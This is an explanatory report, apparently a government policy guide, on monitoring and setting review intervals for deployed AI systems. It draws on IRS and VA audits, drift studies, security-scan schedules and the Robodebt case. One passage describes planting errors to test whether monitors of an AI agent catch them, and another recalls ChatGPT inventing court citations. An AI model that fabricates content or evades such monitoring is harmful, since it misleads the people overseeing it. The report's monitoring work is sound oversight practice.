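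The IRS's statistical reports for February 2023 to December 2024 showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although managers said the system allowed no more than three. IT officials suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the recorded handling time. In April 2025 the IRS changed the system to allow only one chat at a time, but its reports for that autumn still showed 23 employees apparently handling between two and 11 at once. Managers therefore could not use these counts to tell whether the new limit worked, and by December 2025 neither IT officials nor the vendor had found the root cause.

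The records of outcomes were unreliable too. Employees were supposed to close each chat with one code that recorded how it ended, but the reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew the totals did not match but had not investigated why. TIGTA found that some employees chose several codes and others chose none.

The IRS also left out some of the bad outcomes. It ignores chats that taxpayers abandon before they reach an employee. TIGTA found that 46% of chats ended in a resolution when those chats were included and 58% when they were left out, though both figures come from the same flawed data. Abandoned chats rose from about 34,000 in the last 11 months of 2023 to about 103,000 in 2024, so the omission mattered more in 2024. A chat may also count as "resolved" when the employee sent the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

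After an automated session, the IRS chatbot asks whether the information helped, then says the IRS is collecting the answers to improve its service. Officials told TIGTA that they neither collect nor review the answers. The IRS nevertheless made live chat permanent in June 2025.

An agency can catch many errors of this kind before anyone uses the data to identify trends. Its software can reject impossible values, such as a fourth simultaneous chat, and compare totals that should match. Someone should also trace a few figures back to the original records each month, as TIGTA did when it compared the IRS reports with chat transcripts. The agency also needs a separate alert for missing data. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of heating and ventilation systems whose monitoring logs stop after an update, which leaves faults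 undetected.

### Averages that hide a group

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 4% of them wrong. An alert sounds if the error rate goes above 6%. Then something goes wrong for people who apply in a second language, who make up 5% of cases. Their error rate rises from 4% to 24%, while everyone else's stays at 4%:

overall error rate = 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.8% + 1.2% = 5%

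Errors in the group rise from 20 a month to 120 without triggering the alert, because the group's error rate would have to pass 44% before the overall rate passed 6%.

Lowering the alert threshold to 4.5% would catch this case, but it would not show who was affected. In an agency that makes only 1,000 decisions a month, chance alone would set off the alert in about one month in five, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

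Calculating the error rate separately for each group works better. In a group with 500 decisions a month, a jump from 4% to 24% is unmistakable. Smaller groups need higher alert thresholds. In a group with 50 decisions a month, a rate above 6% means at least four errors, which would happen by chance in about one month in seven even if the underlying rate stayed at 4%. An alert set at seven errors would go off by chance about once in 23 years and still have a 97% chance of catching a rise to 24% in the first month.

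An agency can't watch every group. If it watched 40, and each group's alert had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, staff would face at least one false alarm in about a third of months. It makes sense to start with the groups that an error would hurt most, and to add others when they turn up repeatedly in successful appeals. The agency may also need to measure difficult cases separately. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that averages mostly reflect the frequent, easy cases, while much of the risk lies in rare, hard ones.

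### Outcomes known only for the cases the system selected

An agency usually learns whether a decision was right only if somebody investigates it, and the fraud tool determines which claims investigators examine. In the audit example, the share of confirmed fraud would be 65% whether the tool had missed ten frauds or a thousand.

Checking a random sample of the 9,610 claims that the tool did not flag would give managers an estimate of how many frauds it missed, which the monthly figure cannot provide. If investigators check 300 and find fraud in six, or 2%, the tool probably missed about 192 frauds. It caught 252, which would be 57% of the total. The sample is small, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 410, and the share caught from 38% to 78%.

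The IRS has the same difficulty with AI models that help choose which tax returns, or issues within a return, to audit. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025) found that the agency had tested its models before deployment, using pilots and past audit results, but had no adequate process for checking whether models already in use performed better than the older methods.

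One of these models suggests three issues to examine on an individual's return, and the human auditor may drop some or add others. TIGTA suggested that the IRS learn from those changes. If auditors keep adding an issue that often leads to a tax adjustment, the model is missing something. If the model keeps suggesting an issue that rarely leads to one, the IRS should refine the model so that it stops. The IRS agreed to use audit results in this way, subject to staffing and new guidance from the Treasury.

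This comparison is easy because the results are already in IRS systems, but it covers only audited returns. The results also arrive late. Large-business audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average, and the IRS had no results yet for the first 82 large partnerships that another model had selected.

The IRS audits a statistically valid sample of taxpayers through its National Research Program to get a wider view than ordinary audits provide. It has piloted AI for selecting this sample, and MeriTalk reported that GAO found the IRS's documentation of the models incomplete. An AI-assisted sample can still represent all taxpayers if every return has a known chance of selection and analysts weight the results accordingly. If the AI picked only returns that looked suspicious, the sample would have the same blind spot as ordinary audits.

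An agency can also miss a failure by tracking only one outcome. In a pilot, another IRS model increased the tax assessed per hour of audit work, but it also increased the share of audits that led to no change in the tax owed. If the IRS had looked only at revenue, it would have seen a clear success and missed the extra burden on people who had paid the right amount. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA reported.

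### Changes in the data or in how staff use the tool

A model's performance can drift even when nobody has changed the model. TIGTA gives a major change in tax law as a reason to re-evaluate a model. The IRS has a model used to find anomalies in corporate returns, and it trains that model each year on the latest returns to try to limit drift.

Yearly retraining keeps the model current, but it could also cause the model to miss an improper deduction that many companies begin to claim. The model estimates what each line of a return should be and looks for large differences from what the company reported. After training on returns that include the deduction, its estimates could include it too, leaving no large difference to find. The IRS could check for this by running last year's model and this year's on the same returns and examining where their estimates differ.

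Changes in how staff use a tool are often harder to detect, because usage data may show that someone opened it but not why. VA OIG found no means of measuring how widely VA clinicians used the general chatbots in their work. The inspectors had to rely on indirect signs, such as an internal discussion site about the chatbots that had 10,997 active users over 90 days. That is good evidence of interest, but it does not show how many patient notes clinicians wrote with a chatbot's help.

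VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links, while a chatbot produces new text that can go straight into a patient's record. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine has little reason to monitor clinical notes for errors.

A simple remedy is to have clinicians tick a box when a chatbot has drafted part of a note. For the fraud tool, the agency could compare each month's claims with those in the original test on features such as the type of benefit and the share of people who have moved. It should also ask every team with access to the score how they now use it.

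### Updates that the supplier does not announce

When the inspectors reviewed VA's two chatbots, neither could search the web. Before the final report came out, VA told the inspectors that one of the chatbots, Copilot Chat, now could. A test of the older version would reveal little about answers that draw on web pages. VA knew about this change, but an agency may not know when a provider updates its model. Bajaj lists such silent updates among the causes of failure, because they can change the output even when the agency has changed nothing.

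The monthly test cases described earlier can expose some of these updates. The agency should send at least some of the cases through the live system, because a separate test environment may contain a different version of the tool. For example, staff could create a fictional claimant whose claim should go through, mark the record so that no money leaves the agency, and apply through the ordinary website. This also tests the software around the model, including the part that stops payments. The agency should change some cases each month so that the supplier cannot tune the tool to them.

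In March 2025, TIGTA auditors tested 206 paths in the IRS chatbot and found responses that needed improvement in 29, including some with broken links. They also typed in 53 keywords or questions. For 44 of these, the chatbot either failed to recognise the input or gave an insufficient answer, and in some cases it displayed programming code. The IRS's own reports gave session counts and waiting times, so they could not have revealed these problems.

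### Reviewers who approve by habit

An agency's dashboard may show that staff reviewed 100% of an AI tool's output, but they could still have missed errors. Reviewers who nearly always see correct output have little reason to keep checking carefully, and a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Bajaj cites the New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 containing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, and the lawyer's review did not catch them.

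Omissions are especially easy to miss. A clinician may notice an unfamiliar drug in an AI-written draft, but has to remember a missing allergy or go back to the source to notice that it was left out. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of invented content and a 3.5% rate of omitted relevant sentences. The researchers considered 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

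If investigators accept 99% of the fraud tool's scores, the tool may be excellent or the investigators may not be reading the files. To find out which, the agency could slip 40 files with deliberately wrong scores into the investigators' queue over three months. If they catch only 12, and real errors are about as hard to spot, then they are missing about 70% of the tool's wrong scores.

Investigators should know in advance that such tests take place, and someone must remove the planted files before they affect a payment. A poor result may be due more to the workload than to the investigators. The investigator in the audit example had 60 files a day, or eight minutes per file in an eight-hour day.

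### Incidents with nowhere to be reported

VA's health service records medical errors and near misses in a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But clinicians were using chatbots in their work, and the chatbots may have caused errors that the search could not find. The system had no AI category, and VA's patient safety centre told the inspectors that staff might classify an incident by what happened to the patient without identifying the chatbot's role.

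The patient safety centre had noticed the gap and in 2025 asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but it got no formal decision. The centre's AI lead had held only one meeting about AI with the VA office responsible for digital health. The inspectors considered the problem serious enough to issue an early warning in January 2026, five months before their final report. They warned in VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It therefore could not spot patterns of error and use them to make the chatbots safer.

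VA now plans to add an AI category and train staff to report AI-related incidents, with a target date of April 2027. The category will be of limited use unless VA also labels notes that a chatbot helped write, because a clinician who finds a mistake in a colleague's note may not know that AI was involved.

A broader study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), coded cases from the public AI Incident Database and found no evidence of the monitoring described in the EU AI Act in 77.1% of them. Incidents that an organisation detected through its own monitoring met the Act's provisions in 87.5% of cases, compared with 5.3% for those that outsiders detected. Detecting an incident internally is itself evidence of monitoring, so this gap is less informative than it looks. Public accounts may also omit monitoring that took place.

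Complaints and appeals can reveal incidents that staff never report. The benefits agency could take the last 50 complaints it upheld and check what its dashboard showed at the time. If 35 were about long waits and the dashboard had shown no change, the agency would know to start measuring waiting times. But a low number of complaints is weak reassurance, since many people will not know that an AI tool stopped their payment.

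A random sample of ordinary cases also covers people who never complain. In another audit, TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS telephone lines staffed by people and judged that 52 callers, or 26%, had received poor service. The lines took 3.8 million calls in three months, so about a million callers may have received poor service, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### Monitoring AI agents

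AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, such as collecting documents, comparing them and drafting a decision. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) argues that standard metrics miss failures in agents because they capture single moments, average over many cases, measure surface features of the output and track one signal at a time. Bajaj describes a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. In a government agency, letters could similarly remain free of errors while taking less and less account of each person's circumstances.

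To test whether monitoring would notice errors, Boston and colleagues prepared 120 bundles of documents for a financial audit task, planted known errors in some of them, and ran an early-stage agent system 220 times. Their monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference. The monitors did find one of those faults in every run. The researchers therefore recommend repairing such faults before relying on monitoring to catch individual errors.

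The monitors also produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent 243 of them to a person and left the rest to automated tracking. Some sorting like this is necessary, because staff who had to read all 10,453 could easily overlook a serious one.

Four of the five authors work for the company Reins AI. The test covered a single immature system and used invented documents, so the results may not hold for better-built agents. But any agency can use the same method, which is to plant errors and compare the monitoring readings with and without them. If the readings are the same, a lack of alerts is not evidence that the agent is working.

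### Listing the failures that no alert would catch

A reviewer can look for gaps in monitoring before anything has gone wrong. At the benefits agency, this could start with a meeting between the reviewer, the tool's owner, an investigator and someone who handles complaints. The reviewer asks how the tool could harm a claimant without anyone in the room finding out. For each answer, the group works out which figure would change, how soon, and who would see it. The result might look like this:

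| Possible failure | Effect on the monthly share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants wait three months for payment | None | Days until payment for cleared claims, by group |
| Claims from one office arrive without a score, and the payment software treats them as scoring zero | Probably none | A daily count of claims without a score |
| A chatbot's summary leaves out a claimant's evidence | Probably none | A monthly comparison of 30 summaries with the full files |
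| A faulty update triples the number of honest people flagged | A fall, but only after investigators close the files three months later | A daily count of flagged claims |

People tend to think first of the kinds of failure they have already seen, so a list of categories helps them consider others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. The benefits agency's single monthly figure falls entirely within the first category.

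Participants in the NIST workshops also found it unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. Each alert on the list therefore needs a named person to respond and a first step, such as suspending automatic payment stops while someone investigates.

The agency can then test the alert and the response together. It takes a copy of last month's data, raises the error rate for one group to 24%, and runs the copy through the monitoring software. If the software issues an alert but sends it to the mailbox of the analyst who left, the agency has found another gap before it harms a claimant.

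## How often should a deployed system be reviewed?

The best interval between reviews depends on how quickly a failure would harm people, how often new failures arise and how much a review costs. A tool that can stop benefit payments may need a review every few months, while every two years may be enough for one that sorts internal mail. M-25-21 leaves the interval to agencies, so each agency has to set its own and decide which events should trigger an early review.

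### Four ways to set the timing

A fixed calendar is the simplest method. If the agency reviews every system each January, anyone can see which reviews are overdue. The reviews happen even if nobody has noticed a problem, so they can catch slow changes, such as the fraud tool's growing tendency to flag people who have moved house. But the findings go out of date between reviews. If the supplier sends a faulty update in February, the next review is eleven months away. A uniform calendar also gives a tool that tidies meeting notes as much attention as one that can leave people without income.

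Setting review intervals by risk level focuses effort on the systems whose failures would do the most harm. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, recommends re-evaluating AI models at least once a year, and considering more frequent checks where a failure would put patients at greater risk. But if an agency rates a system's risk too low, reviewers will reach that system last. Risk level also doesn't measure how quickly a system changes. Two high-impact tools may need different intervals if one has stayed the same since 2023 and the supplier updates the other every month.

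Reviews triggered by specific events take place when reviewers are most likely to find something new. For medical laboratories, *High Time for Pathology AI* lists changes to scanners, staining, workflow, software and models as reasons to reassess an AI tool. At the benefits agency, similar reasons would include a new threshold or a second team using the score. But a trigger works only if someone notices the change, and people can miss a series of small ones. A manager who lowers the threshold by two points at a time gets from 80 to 60 in ten steps, none of which looks significant. Staff should compare each new setting with the one in force at the last review, not with last month's.

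Continuous automated checks find problems soonest, since a daily count can expose a faulty update the next morning. NIST (2011) calls checks "continuous" if they are frequent enough to support decisions about risk, even if they don't run non-stop. Managers may treat a dashboard with no alerts as a substitute for a review. NIST's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* compares collecting metrics from untested controls to using a broken scale. Checking accuracy also requires knowing which decisions were right, and Rao and colleagues cite research that found such information is often late, expensive or unavailable.

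An agency with many systems will probably need all four methods. The risk level can set the longest permitted gap between reviews, and triggers can shorten it. Automated checks run between reviews, and scheduled reviews take place even when nothing seems to have changed.

### A simple model of the interval

Suppose an agency reviews a system every T years, and each review costs c dollars. Silent failures, which only a review would reveal, arise at a rate of r per year, and each does h dollars of harm per year until a review finds it.

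The reviews cost c/T per year. A failure can start at any time between two reviews, so on average it lasts half an interval, T/2, before a reviewer finds it. With r failures a year, the total is

yearly cost = c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval saves money on reviews but lets each failure do more harm. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh))

For the fraud tool, suppose a review costs $40,000, a silent failure occurs every two years on average (r = 0.5), and each failure does $640,000 of harm per year. The best interval is then √(80,000/320,000) = 0.5 years, or six months.

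| Interval | Reviews, per year | Harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $160,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 6 months | $80,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| 1 year | $40,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 years | $20,000 | $320,000 | $340,000 |

The agency only needs to know roughly whether a failure would do tens of thousands of dollars of harm a year or millions. An interval twice or half the best length costs only 25% more, and because of the square root, an estimate of harm that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two.

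The choice of review interval depends on whose harm the agency counts. The agency pays for the reviews, but claimants suffer most of the harm from a failure. If the agency's own losses were a quarter of the total and managers counted only those, they would choose yearly reviews instead of six-monthly ones.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) develops a more complex version of this trade-off. Its method aims to keep a model's reliability steady while limiting the total cost of interventions. It times interventions using the model's measured reliability and signs of change in the data, rather than a fixed interval T.

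### Reviews that miss failures

The basic model assumes that every review finds every failure. Suppose instead that each review finds an existing failure with probability p. The first review comes T/2 after the failure starts, on average. It takes 1/p reviews on average to find the failure, so the agency waits a further 1/p − 1 intervals:

mean time undetected = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If reviews are held every T months and catch every failure, a failure goes undetected for an average of T/2 months. If each review misses half of failures, the average rises to 3T/2. In the example, six-monthly reviews would leave a failure undetected for an average of nine months instead of three, and the total yearly cost would double to $320,000.

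More frequent reviews would help a little. The best interval would fall to about three and a half months, at a yearly cost of $277,000. A more thorough review could save more. If a review costing $80,000 found every failure, the agency could hold one every eight and a half months and bring the yearly cost down to $226,000. On these assumptions, a review that found every failure would be the better choice at up to three times the original price.

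The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the failure. A reviewer who reads the same file in the same way will probably miss the same thing each time, so it makes sense to vary the method, for example by interviewing investigators at one review and running a new test on recent claims at the next.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes failures are equally likely on any day, which is unrealistic for AI that changes often. Suppose all the fraud tool's silent failures arrive with supplier updates on 1 March and 1 September. If the agency reviews the tool two weeks after each update, failures do about $12,000 of harm a year. If it reviews the tool just before each update, the harm is nearly $160,000. Both schedules have a six-month interval and cost the same, so an agency that knows its supplier's release dates should schedule reviews soon after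 them.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to repair a failure. In the example, a three-month repair would add $80,000 of harm a year, whatever the review interval (a section below covers repairs). The model also treats the rate of harm as constant, but harm would grow if more offices started using a faulty tool. In that case the agency should review the tool at a shorter interval than the formula gives.

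Some harms are hard to price, and an agency may not want to put a dollar figure on an unlawful refusal of benefits. It can instead decide the longest time it would tolerate an undetected failure and use that as the maximum interval between reviews. A limit of three months means at least quarterly reviews, and even these reviews meet the limit only if they find every failure.

The failure rate is the hardest input to estimate because one system's record contains so little information. Even if perfect reviews found no failures in a tool over four years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75 failures a year. Agencies can estimate the rate more accurately by pooling records from similar systems. If reviewers find 12 silent failures that began in the past year across 40 comparable tools, the rate is about 0.3 failures per tool a year.

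### How quickly do deployed models lose accuracy?

The best-known figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy got worse with age in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and compared its error with that at the time of training.

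*High Time for Pathology AI* treats loss of accuracy as a risk rather than a certainty, and warns against reading the 91% figure as the share of deployed tools that will degrade. The same caution applies to government AI. The patterns that Vela and colleagues found are more useful for planning reviews. Some models stayed accurate for years. One neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a simpler model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed acceptable but individual errors became much less predictable, a change that an average would hide.

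Later studies report very different speeds:

- A classifier that predicted engagement with questions on an online forum became useless within a year, according to *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026). Its score on a measure where 0.5 equals guessing fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Retraining it every quarter kept it much more stable.
- A mobile operator's model for predicting which customers would leave met its targets for up to five months, as *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports.
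- Four models in a study cited by *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) remained effective for more than a year before a gradual decline. The same review describes strong evidence of deterioration in five models of cardiac surgery risk, tested on UK data from 2012 to 2019.
- Forecasts of computer processor and memory use showed no general decline. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked 16 series and found mostly steady accuracy, with sudden drops on some machines.

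Large language models also become outdated. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) cites loss of performance on newer data even in models such as GPT-4. A chatbot that explains benefit rules could give last year's answer after the rules change, even though the model itself is the same.

None of these studies tested a government benefits or tax system, so an agency can't take a value for r from them. They do show that an agency shouldn't assume a model will decline gradually enough to give it time to notice. A model that has been stable for a year may still need a check in its second year.

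They also give reason to doubt review schedules that rely on automatic drift alarms. When the mobile operator's model began to raise more false alarms, the standard indicators of changing or missing data did not explain why. Vela and colleagues likewise concluded that changes in the data alone are not a reliable signal for rechecking a model. An agency that reviewed the fraud tool only when incoming claims looked unusual could miss a decline in its accuracy for a long time, so it also needs scheduled checks of whether the tool's decisions are right.

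Retraining can restore a model's accuracy, but the retrained model needs checking too. In one hospital model, the patient's age and gender could raise the predicted waiting time, lower it or make no difference, depending on when Vela and colleagues had trained the model. A bias test of one version may therefore be a poor guide to a version trained later. Retraining may also be the wrong remedy. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that some clinical models lost accuracy because of technical errors after a change in information systems, such as a new data standard. Staff could fix those errors without changing the model.

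There is much less evidence on how often suppliers change their models. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named rapid releases by suppliers as a difficulty, but the report gives no rates and lists the right frequency of monitoring as an open question. An agency can estimate how often its own supplier changes the tool by using the fixed monthly test cases described earlier. If the scores change in four months out of twelve, the supplier has probably changed the tool at least four times that year, and a yearly review mostly describes versions no longer in use.

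### How information security sets its intervals

Federal agencies have dealt with this question for longer in information security, where NIST's 2011 guidance recommends checking a control more often if it is likely to change, protects a high-impact system or has a known weakness. The guidance also suggests following the supplier's patch schedule, so that an agency scans a product at least monthly if the manufacturer issues monthly patches. Under the same guidance, an agency that loses staff should adjust how often it checks controls so that someone still analyses the results.

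NIST also allows different intervals within one control. In its example, an organisation seldom needs to recheck its list of account types but should often check that it has closed the accounts of people who have left. The benefits agency could likewise reconsider the legal basis for the fraud tool every two years, test for bias every six months and check the threshold setting daily.

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, sets its frequencies by both risk and likelihood of change. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends these maximum intervals between security checks, with class D the strictest:

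| Certification class | Parts likely to drift | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 6 months |
| B | 1 month | 6 months |
| C | 14 days | 1 month |
| D | 7 days | 1 month |

Providers should also run checks on new or significantly changed parts. They must treat a failure of the checking process, or an out-of-date description of a control, as a vulnerability. AI teams could adopt this rule. For example, if the monthly test cases did not run in May, the agency would record a fault and fix it instead of leaving a gap in a chart.

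In addition to these more frequent checks, most providers must have an independent assessment every year under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). Under the older of FedRAMP's two sets of requirements, each yearly assessment must include some controls, plus any that failed the last time they were assessed. The rest must be assessed at least once every three years, though FedRAMP would prefer assessors to cover every control each year.

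Review intervals can become outdated. In June 2026, after a new federal directive on security updates, FedRAMP (2026) declared that monthly scans, which most of its older certified services relied on, were insufficient. It made the new rules mandatory from 7 December 2026 instead of June 2027. Frequency was only part of the problem, because the new rules also rank weaknesses by how exposed and exploitable they are.

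Agencies can't simply copy these frequencies for AI reviews. A security scanner can compare software with a list of known weaknesses every night. To find out whether a fraud tool is unfair to people who recently moved, someone has to choose the comparison, wait for investigators to close the files, and then interpret the results.

Finding unrecorded AI is closer to a security scan. *BOD 23-01*, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, required civilian agencies to search their networks automatically for connected equipment every seven days from April 2023, and to start scans for vulnerabilities every 14 days. Agencies only have to do the AI inventory once a year, but they could search their network logs for new AI services every week with little extra work. They can't assume that their existing equipment scans will find these services. The directive excludes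 online software that a third party manages, which is how many AI tools reach staff.

### A sample schedule for 100 systems

The following schedule is an illustration for an invented agency, not a standard. It assumes that the agency has 12 high-impact systems, close to the federal share, and that a reviewer costs $2,000 a day, including testing and overheads. A 20-day review therefore costs $40,000, the figure used in the model.

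| Systems | Longest interval | Reviews per year | Days per review | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high-impact systems that change often or can do harm quickly | 6 months | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| 8 other high-impact systems | 1 year | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| 28 lower-rated systems that affect the public | 1 year | 28 | 5 | 140 |
| 60 internal tools | 2 years | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Reviews after changes or incidents | As needed | About 10 | 8 | 80 |
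| Total | | About 84 | | 570 |

At 220 working days per person, this takes between two and three full-time reviewers. Each quarter they would review two of the four fast-changing systems, two of the other high-impact systems, seven of the systems that affect the public, and seven or eight internal tools. Where possible, they would schedule reviews shortly after planned supplier updates.

Between reviews, the teams that run the 12 high-impact systems would check volumes and missing data daily and run the fixed test cases monthly. A retrained model, a supplier update, a new threshold, a new group of users, a change in the law or a run of upheld complaints would each prompt an extra review. That review could cover only what had changed, but a partial review should not postpone the next full one, or a system with frequent small updates might never get a full review.

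The agency can test a review interval by calculating the failure rate and harm that would justify it. A one-day check that costs $2,000 is best done every two years if rh = 2c/T² = $1,000, for example if a tool fails silently once in ten years and the failure does $10,000 of harm per year. If managers think a failure in one of the 60 internal tools would do far more harm, they should shorten its interval, and they may also have rated its risk too low.

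An agency with fewer reviewers has to lengthen some of the intervals. In the model, total harm for a fixed number of reviewer days is lowest when all the intervals are lengthened in the same proportion. If the agency had only half the 490 days for scheduled reviews, the six-month interval would become a year and the two-year interval four years. It might reasonably keep the four riskiest systems at six months anyway, because their failures can leave people without income. The other 96 systems would then share 85 days instead of 330, and their intervals would be almost four times as long as in the table.

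## Who should do the reviewing, and how independent must they be?

For most reviews, a colleague from another team is independent enough. A high-impact system also needs an occasional review by someone who can get evidence without its owners' help and report to people above them.

The people closest to a system know it best but have the most to lose by finding fault with it. In the invented benefits agency, the analyst who runs the fraud tool could easily notice that it stops payments before an investigator has seen the claim. But she helped choose the tool, her manager writes her appraisal, and a bad review would mean months of extra work for both of them. An outside auditor has none of these worries, but may have to learn how the tool works from the same analyst.

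Suppose the analyst would notice 80% of serious faults but report only half of those, so that she brings 40% to light. An outsider who notices 50% and reports 95% of them does slightly better, at 47.5%. If the two work separately, the share of faults that at least one of them reports is

1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.475) = 0.685

or 68.5%. These figures are made up, but they show why an agency gains from using both kinds of reviewer. The gain shrinks if the outsider relies on the analyst for information, because the outsider will then tend to miss whatever she leaves out.

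### Six possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague from another team | Knows the agency's work and can start quickly | May need a favour from the reviewed team next month |
| Central AI office | Knows the rules and sees many systems | Often has to promote AI as well, and may have approved the system |
| Internal audit | Examines the evidence directly and reports to the top of the agency | May depend on the managers it audits, and may lack AI skills |
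| Inspector general | Can publish, and management can't stop an audit | Chooses its own subjects, so the agency can't count on a regular review |
| Shared government audit service | Can compare agencies and employ specialists whom one agency couldn't keep busy | Knows each agency less well |
| Outside contractor | Can supply rare technical skills at short notice | Works within a contract that the agency writes and pays for |

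Borrowing a reviewer from another team is the cheapest option. Two teams that review each other both have a reason to be lenient, so it is better to arrange the reviews in a ring. The pensions team could review the fraud unit, the fraud unit could review the housing team, and the housing team could review the pensions team.

A central AI office is further from the project but may not be neutral about AI. US Department of Defense officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was tasked with speeding up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. In August 2025 the department moved the division's parent office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. A reviewer there who wanted to stop a system might have to persuade a superior whose job is to develop new technology.

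An inspector general can examine the central office itself. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the parent office was overdue in writing a plan to carry out the department's AI strategy, and that its role was unclear to others in the department. But legal independence does not guarantee vigorous oversight. *Trump's IG pick at the VA is 'watering down' oversight* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some employees of the Veterans Affairs inspector general allege that their office has weakened its oversight.

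Britain and the Netherlands each have an internal audit service that government departments share. The British Government Internal Audit Agency belongs to the Treasury, and the Dutch Central Government Audit Service belongs to the Ministry of Finance, so the head of an audited department doesn't control the auditors' careers. A shared service could also examine similar chatbots at five ministries and notice that one ministry had skipped a test the other four ran. But the service is still part of the government, and in Britain the audited department still has a say in who else sees the report.

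### Robodebt: an independent review that missed the central fault

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt tried to recover overpaid benefits between 2015 and 2019. It used an automated calculation with fixed rules, not machine learning, but it is still a useful case here because its central fault remained for more than two years after an independent watchdog reviewed it in 2017.

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how the scheme worked. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year, then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay money.

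A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claim benefits for the other 13, when there is no work. The worker's average income is A$1,000 a fortnight over all 26, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, even though they reported everything correctly.

Staff had used averaging before, but only after trying "every possible means" of finding a person's real earnings. They had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. The department also stopped asking employers for pay records. The system now applied the average to anyone who didn't respond, and to many people who responded without realising they had to enter their pay for each fortnight.

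After a surge of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates grievances against federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The acting Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), reported the results that April in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. His staff investigated complaints, visited the department, read its documents and met community groups. They examined the accuracy of the debts, a 10% recovery fee, the letters and website, the difficulty of finding old payslips, and the department's planning and staff training.

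The inquiry did some good. It found that the first letters had left out the compliance helpline's telephone number, and the department stopped automatically charging the fee to people who responded. But Glenn was satisfied that the debts were correct "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. This meant that the system calculated correctly from the figures it had, even if those figures were an average that bore no relation to what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

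The report's own case studies pointed to the larger problem. In five of them, reassessment cut the total debt from about A$16,200 to A$1,200. These people had complained, so their debts were probably more overstated than most. But the department admitted that it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, and Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample.

He would have done better to draw a sample himself and compare the debts with payslips or bank records. If half of the averaged debts had been too high, a random sample of ten would have had a one in 1,024 chance (0.5^10) of including none that were too high.

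### What the departments told the Ombudsman

Glenn made eight recommendations, but none addressed whether averaging was lawful. The review had focused more on other matters from the start. After a meeting on 16 January 2017, a Human Services official wrote to a colleague that the review would focus on implementation, and that the Ombudsman's staff had said they were comfortable with the policy.

Human Services told the Ombudsman's office that its method of raising debts had not changed and it had only automated the calculation. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, Social Services officials did not mention this advice at the January meeting.

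Two days after the meeting, a Social Services official asked one of the department's lawyers whether averaging income as a "last resort" was lawful. The lawyer later recalled being told that the department needed a legal justification. The question was also much narrower than the practice, since the system averaged income without first trying to get pay records from employers.

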